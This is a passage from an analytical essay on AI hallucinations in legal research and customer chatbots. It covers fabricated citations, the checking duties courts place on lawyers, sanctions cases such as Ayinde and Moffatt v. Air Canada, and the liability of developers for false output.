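Other studies also found rapid growth in fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes a *Lancet* study of biomedical papers, which found that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports fabricated references in nearly 300 papers, most of them from 2025, at leading language technology conferences.

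Such counts can be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which had reported a rate of 17% in surveys of research on language models. Rereading the reference lists from the source files showed that only about 0.14% of the references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues reduce this risk by subtracting the share of references that failed to match before ChatGPT was released.

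Even their method could become less reliable over time. In the last step, they accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. This is a sensible way to recognize obscure works, but an invented title would also pass once enough papers had copied it.

*Varghese* has entered the legal record in a similar way. Judge Castel's order names the fake case many times, so a search for it in a database of real decisions can now return a genuine document. Anyone who reads the whole order will learn that the case does not exist, but a retrieval system may give a model only a short excerpt.

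Developers sometimes add generated material to reference collections on purpose, as in the Licensing Oracle's graph of rivers. *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations* (Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose) proposes using language models to infer facts missing from such graphs. This would let a checker assess more claims, but an inferred entry isn't independent evidence unless someone compares it with an outside source. Labeling inferred entries would at least let users treat them differently from checked ones.

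It is much less clear how often chatbots repeat these errors. Zhao and colleagues counted invented references in papers, not in chatbot answers that draw on those papers.

### Questions that no source settles

Even the best sources leave some questions unanswered. In the EBU study, Perplexity answered that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor permits it. A lawyer faces a similar gap when no court has ruled on a question. A grounded answer can describe the closest cases and the arguments on each side, and state that the question is open. It can also predict what a court would do, but the sources support only the reasons for that prediction.

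The claim that no court has ruled on a question also needs support. Proving it requires a search of every relevant court, whereas a single decision is enough to prove that a court has ruled. A small collection is therefore poor evidence for this kind of claim, however carefully its editors have checked it.

Sources cannot always settle contested questions. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A source can establish what Orbán has done and who calls him a dictator, but people who agree on those facts may still disagree about whether he is one. Dolci and colleagues propose handling opinions separately from facts, by checking whether an answer covers a range of views instead of comparing it with a database.

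Very recent events may not yet have a source to check against. When assistants were asked how many people died in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, 47% of answers had significant problems. Early counts soon go out of date, and the Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often combine articles from different dates. A figure is safer when given with its date and the name of whoever counted. In the first hour after an event, the best answer may be that nobody knows. A BBC journalist criticized Gemini for not saying so in response to a different question.

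Chatbots can handle such uncertainty well. When researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts rather than audited data, and did not endorse them.

### Reliability and coverage

Checking takes time, so a publisher with a fixed number of editors can check a small collection thoroughly or a large one lightly. The same trade-off appeared in an older comparison of scientific search engines, *Propagation of errors in citation networks*. Unlike Scopus, PubMed warned users about retracted papers in its search results, but it found far fewer documents.

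Suppose a curated collection contains answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions, and 99% of those answers are right. The open web offers answers to 980 of the questions, and 90% of those are right. A system that always follows its source, and declines when it finds nothing, would get these results:

| Source | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated collection | 594 | 6 | 400 |
| Open web | 882 | 98 | 20 |

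The web gives 288 more right answers than the curated collection, but also 92 more wrong ones. The curated collection is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than about 3.1 times as much harm as a right one does good. These numbers are invented, but a lawyer who thinks one false citation outweighs 19 real ones should clearly prefer the curated collection.

The system could also use the curated collection first and search the web only for the remaining 400 questions. This is sensible if each answer shows which kind of source it came from. Otherwise, users cannot tell which answers need more checking.

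Armendariz regards outside sources as a partial remedy, but their limits depend on the kind of source. A curated collection can prevent nearly all errors, but only on the questions it covers. The web can help with almost any question but leaves errors scattered among the answers. Lawyers can plan for a gap in coverage more easily than for scattered errors, provided the system declines to answer instead of answering from the model's weights. A narrow, expert source does not guarantee that the system will decline, as the errors of Ask Practical Law AI showed.

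## Who must check, and what the law asks

Even a good model with a well-kept database makes some mistakes, so someone has to check its answers before relying on them. Armendariz gives lawyers three rules for doing this:

1. Treat a model's output as a hypothesis until a verified source confirms it.
2. Take most care where precedent is sparse.
3. Read the opinion itself, even when the citation is real.

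The rules don't depend on his theory. A lawyer who expected developers to eliminate hallucination in a few years would still have good reason to follow the rules now.

### Duties that already bind lawyers

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the filing's legal arguments have support. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) explained in Formal Opinion 512 how its ethics rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is only advisory, but most states model their binding rules on the ABA's.

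The ABA expects lawyers to review AI output before filing it, and to correct misstatements of law, misleading arguments and omissions of controlling authority. Checking for omissions goes beyond Armendariz's rules. A lawyer who reads every case cited in a draft may still not notice that it omits a later decision that changed the law.

For other work, the ABA is more lenient than Armendariz. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the ABA's opinion lets the level of verification "depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate doesn't have to reread every contract the tool summarizes after that. Armendariz would treat each summary as provisional. The ABA's approach is more practical for a thousand contracts, as long as the sample resembles the rest.

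English lawyers have a more specific duty. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments and the databases of reputable publishers, before relying on them professionally. This duty is close to Armendariz's first rule, but courts and regulators can enforce the duty.

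The judgment covered two cases. In one, the barrister Sarah Forey had cited five nonexistent cases, as Lewis Silkin's *AI use in the legal industry* (2025) recounts. She had also written that the Housing Act "requires" a council to house someone who is challenging a homelessness decision, when the Act says the council "may" do so. A quick search would have shown that the five cases did not exist, but the Act is real, so she would have had to read it to find the other mistake.

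In the other case, the solicitor Abid Hussain had relied on his client's research for a claim. The claim was for £89.4 million and the research included 18 fake cases, according to the New Law Journal. The High Court held that the duty to check also covers research by other people, including trainees and clients.

Lawyers can also use AI without meaning to. Forey said that she may have run ordinary web searches without realising that the results included AI summaries. A senior Crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court seems to have made a similar mistake. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". A firm could prevent this kind of error by checking every citation, but not by banning chatbots.

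The High Court rightly did not limit the duty to check to obscure law, since models also make mistakes about ordinary cases and well-known subjects. Armendariz's second rule is useful for deciding where to spend extra time, but using it to decide which citations to skip would be a mistake.

Some courts want lawyers to confirm that they have checked. Florida now requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited" (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered an AI certification rule but rejected it. In England, the Civil Justice Council recommended in October 2026 that lawyers who take responsibility for a document should not have to declare that AI was used to prepare it (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court*, 2026). The recommendation seems sensible,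 because a lawyer's duty is the same whoever or whatever wrote the first draft.

The Council took a different view of evidence, recommending that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and that expert witnesses make a similar declaration. These are still recommendations. One reason for them is that a statement may be accurate without being in the witness's own words. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement. Even if every fact in the statement had matched the transcript, the court would not have been reading the mother's own account.

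### What courts have punished

English courts can criticise a lawyer publicly, order them to pay costs, strike out the case, refer them to a regulator, start contempt proceedings or call in the police. Contempt carries up to two years in prison, but carelessness is not enough to prove it; the lawyer must have known the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. The High Court added that public criticism alone will rarely be enough for fake material. It referred Forey and Hussain to their regulators and did not start contempt proceedings.

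American penalties vary widely. In Vaquill's summaries of leading decisions, much depends on what the lawyer did after the problem came to light.

| Decision | What the lawyers did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Found the problem before a hearing, did not tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days |
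| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | Deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported | $110,204.38 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Was not forthcoming about the errors | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) | Did not disclose the use of AI when asking to correct a filing | $2,500 each, and six months' suspension from that court |

In both *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that more candour might have reduced the penalty. The Ninth Circuit also made the firm in *Lnu* certify its filings for two years.

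Using a reputable tool is not a defence. The lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 decision of the Sixth Circuit, had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Repeated errors can also lead to a lawyer's removal from a case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing his clients any further, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, after finding inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings.

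### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a public list of such cases since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI remained unproven. He does not try to count every fake citation, and the list cannot include errors that nobody noticed.

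The total of 2,334 includes people who represented themselves and lawyers with no recorded professional sanction. When Vaquill downloaded the data in October, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved a lawyer. Of those 587, only 116 recorded a professional sanction. At least 158 involved a payment made or due, and the median amount was $3,000. Courts often never learned which tool was responsible, and only 117 of the 587 entries name one. ChatGPT appears most often, but some 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers.

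British figures look similar. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of his 100 entries, which include suspected and disputed cases, to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers and their firms. Professional duties therefore do not apply to most of the people on either list. As anotherpanacea points out, a lawyer is answerable for a false citation partly because a court can take away her right to practise. Someone fighting an eviction without a lawyer has no such right to lose, and may have no access to a commercial database. The Civil Justice Council called for work on guidance for these litigants "as a matter of urgency".

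The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He mainly credits better models and tools, and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem in court. The improvement in closed-book scores makes his explanation plausible. But courts decide these matters some time after the filing, and he may still find more decisions from recent months. Even so, about 60% of the cases on his list date from 2026.

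The count could also fall because the errors are getting harder to spot. Retrieval removes invented sources more effectively than it removes misdescriptions of real ones, and an opposing lawyer who looks up a citation and finds that the case exists may not read further. Lee had expected better technology to have solved the problem by now, but still considers it significant. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate or use the data to determine who is right.

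### What checking costs and misses

Small error rates matter more in long documents. Suppose that a brief has 40 citations and that each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

Without checking, this would fall to 5% only if the error rate for each citation fell to about 0.13%, or one in 780.

The share of briefs containing a mistake depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose instead that nine briefs in ten have no errors, while the tenth is on a subject the model handles badly and has an error rate of 20%. The average error rate is still 2%, but only about 10% of briefs contain a mistake, and those have eight on average. If errors cluster this way, a lawyer who finds one bad citation has reason to suspect the others in the same brief.

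A checker who misses some errors still helps. With the original assumptions, the chance that a brief goes to court with at least one wrong citation falls as follows:

| Share of errors the checker catches | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 1% |

The evidence on which row is realistic is indirect. Before publication, journals removed only about 15% of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues traced from biology preprints. But reviewers do not usually look up every reference, and a lawyer who does should catch nearly all the nonexistent cases.

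Judging whether a real case supports a claim is harder than checking that the case exists. Even Magesh and colleagues' graders, who were looking for errors, disagreed on the label for about one response in seven. A lawyer reading a fluent draft with correctly formatted and mostly sound citations probably pays less attention than those graders did.

Some lawyers have failed to correct their filings even after a court or opponent pointed out the errors. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, then removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more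 than 200 employees. The court fined him $2,500 but spared the firm. These examples show how checking can fail, but not how often, because successful checks leave no court record.

The main burden of checking citations is time. Confirming that 40 cases exist might take a lawyer under an hour, and software can do it in seconds. Reading the relevant parts of 40 opinions at 15 minutes each takes ten hours. The ABA lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge for time spent reviewing AI drafts, so clients may pay for much of this. If one of the 40 citations is wrong, a lawyer who checks only ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it.

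When a filing's author does not check it for errors, other people have to. In a ruling quoted in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Judge Linda Kevins of New York complained that such errors waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money. She added that fake opinions may harm the reputations of the judges named as their authors.

### Businesses that answer customers with a chatbot

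A customer is in a different position from a lawyer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another.

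The decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt's conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT was released, so it may not have involved a large language model. This hardly affects the court's reasoning, which concerned what the airline told its customers, not how the software worked.

English law would probably treat such a case similarly. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, published a statement on AI harms. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the group concluded that a business cannot escape responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier statements by the group.

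CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which discusses the draft, explains that liability for a chatbot's careless statement would probably depend on whether someone had assumed responsibility for it and whether the user had reasonably relied on it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the final position as largely unchanged. By this test, Moffatt could reasonably rely on an airline's account of its own fares. Steven Schwartz would have a much weaker claim against OpenAI over *Varghese* because, as a lawyer, he had a professional duty to look the case up.

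### Developers

Developers are further from the harm, and a contract often decides who bears the loss. Where there is no contract, negligence usually applies, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, and a claimant must show a duty of care, a breach of it and resulting harm. The Taskforce thinks that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. But a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*. Foreseeability depends on the system's capabilities and limitations, its autonomy and how closely people should have supervised it.

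Product liability is stricter, because a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. But the Taskforce's draft view is that chatbots fall outside the current UK Act. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates for injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help someone who lost a lawsuit or a job because of a false answer.

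People have also sued developers for defamation. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe or publish the statement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, given the company's warnings, would not have taken the output as fact. The court also declined to treat releasing a system that makes mistakes as negligent in itself. A developer would find it harder to defend a case in which a reader believed the statement and the claimant lost money as a result. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, brought such a case against Google in 2025, alleging that it lost customers because an AI summary in search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it.

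The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The campaign group noyb relied on this rule in a 2024 complaint that ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong birthday for a public figure. According to the complaint, OpenAI told him that it could block information about him but could not correct it. In 2025 noyb filed another complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, alleging that ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of two of his children. These are allegations, not rulings, but they are difficult for OpenAI to answer because its product stores facts in weights instead of in entries that someone can edit.

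Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers to declare that level in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The EU originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay for many systems, until December 2027 at the latest.

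The accuracy rule applies to tools in the high-risk category, which includes those that help judges research and interpret the law. It does not apply to ordinary chatbots, or to the tools that lawyers in private practice use to research the law and draft briefs for judges.

### Whether unavoidable error is an excuse

If Armendariz is right that no model of the present kind can avoid stating falsehoods, a developer might use his argument as a defence. Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection, so if every available design makes mistakes, one mistake does not prove that the developer was careless. A developer who has worked to reduce errors and has warned users about the rest has arguably done all that anyone could. The Georgia court reasoned broadly this way in Walters's case.

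The opposite argument starts from the same fact. A company that knows its product will state falsehoods can foresee the harm, so it has more reason to test the product, warn people and add checks. Under the Taskforce's approach, a developer would struggle to call an invented citation unforeseeable, because OpenAI warned of plausible but incorrect answers on the day it launched ChatGPT. A task force of European data protection authorities went further in 2024, taking the position that technical impossibility does not excuse a company from complying with the GDPR, and that warning users about unreliable output is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

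Foreseeability also counts against users. The High Court wrote in a footnote that false output from these tools "is a result of their operational design", which is close to Armendariz's view. It still held the lawyers responsible for checking, because the risks were well known. A developer could similarly argue that a professional who ignored its warnings was partly to blame. The Taskforce thinks a commercial user is more likely than a private one to bear part of the loss.

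These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because negligence usually turns on whether a particular precaution was worth taking. The American judge Learned Hand put this in a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that 2% of a legal tool's citations are invented, and that each one that reaches a court costs $3,000. The expected loss is $60 per citation. Even if lawyers catch 90% of the inventions, $6 remains, so a developer that could look up each citation automatically for a few cents should do so. An hour of a lawyer's time costs much more than $60, so the formula wouldn't justify spending that long on every citation for this reason alone, although a lawyer may need to read the case anyway to argue from it.

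The claim that some errors are inevitable therefore does not excuse an error that a simple check would have prevented. Such a check can now catch most invented citations, whatever the model's architecture. The defence is more plausible for a subtle misreading of a real judicial opinion, which no current software reliably detects, but a court would still want to know what the developer had promised. A company that advertises "hallucination-free" citations will find it hard to argue that everyone knew its product made mistakes.
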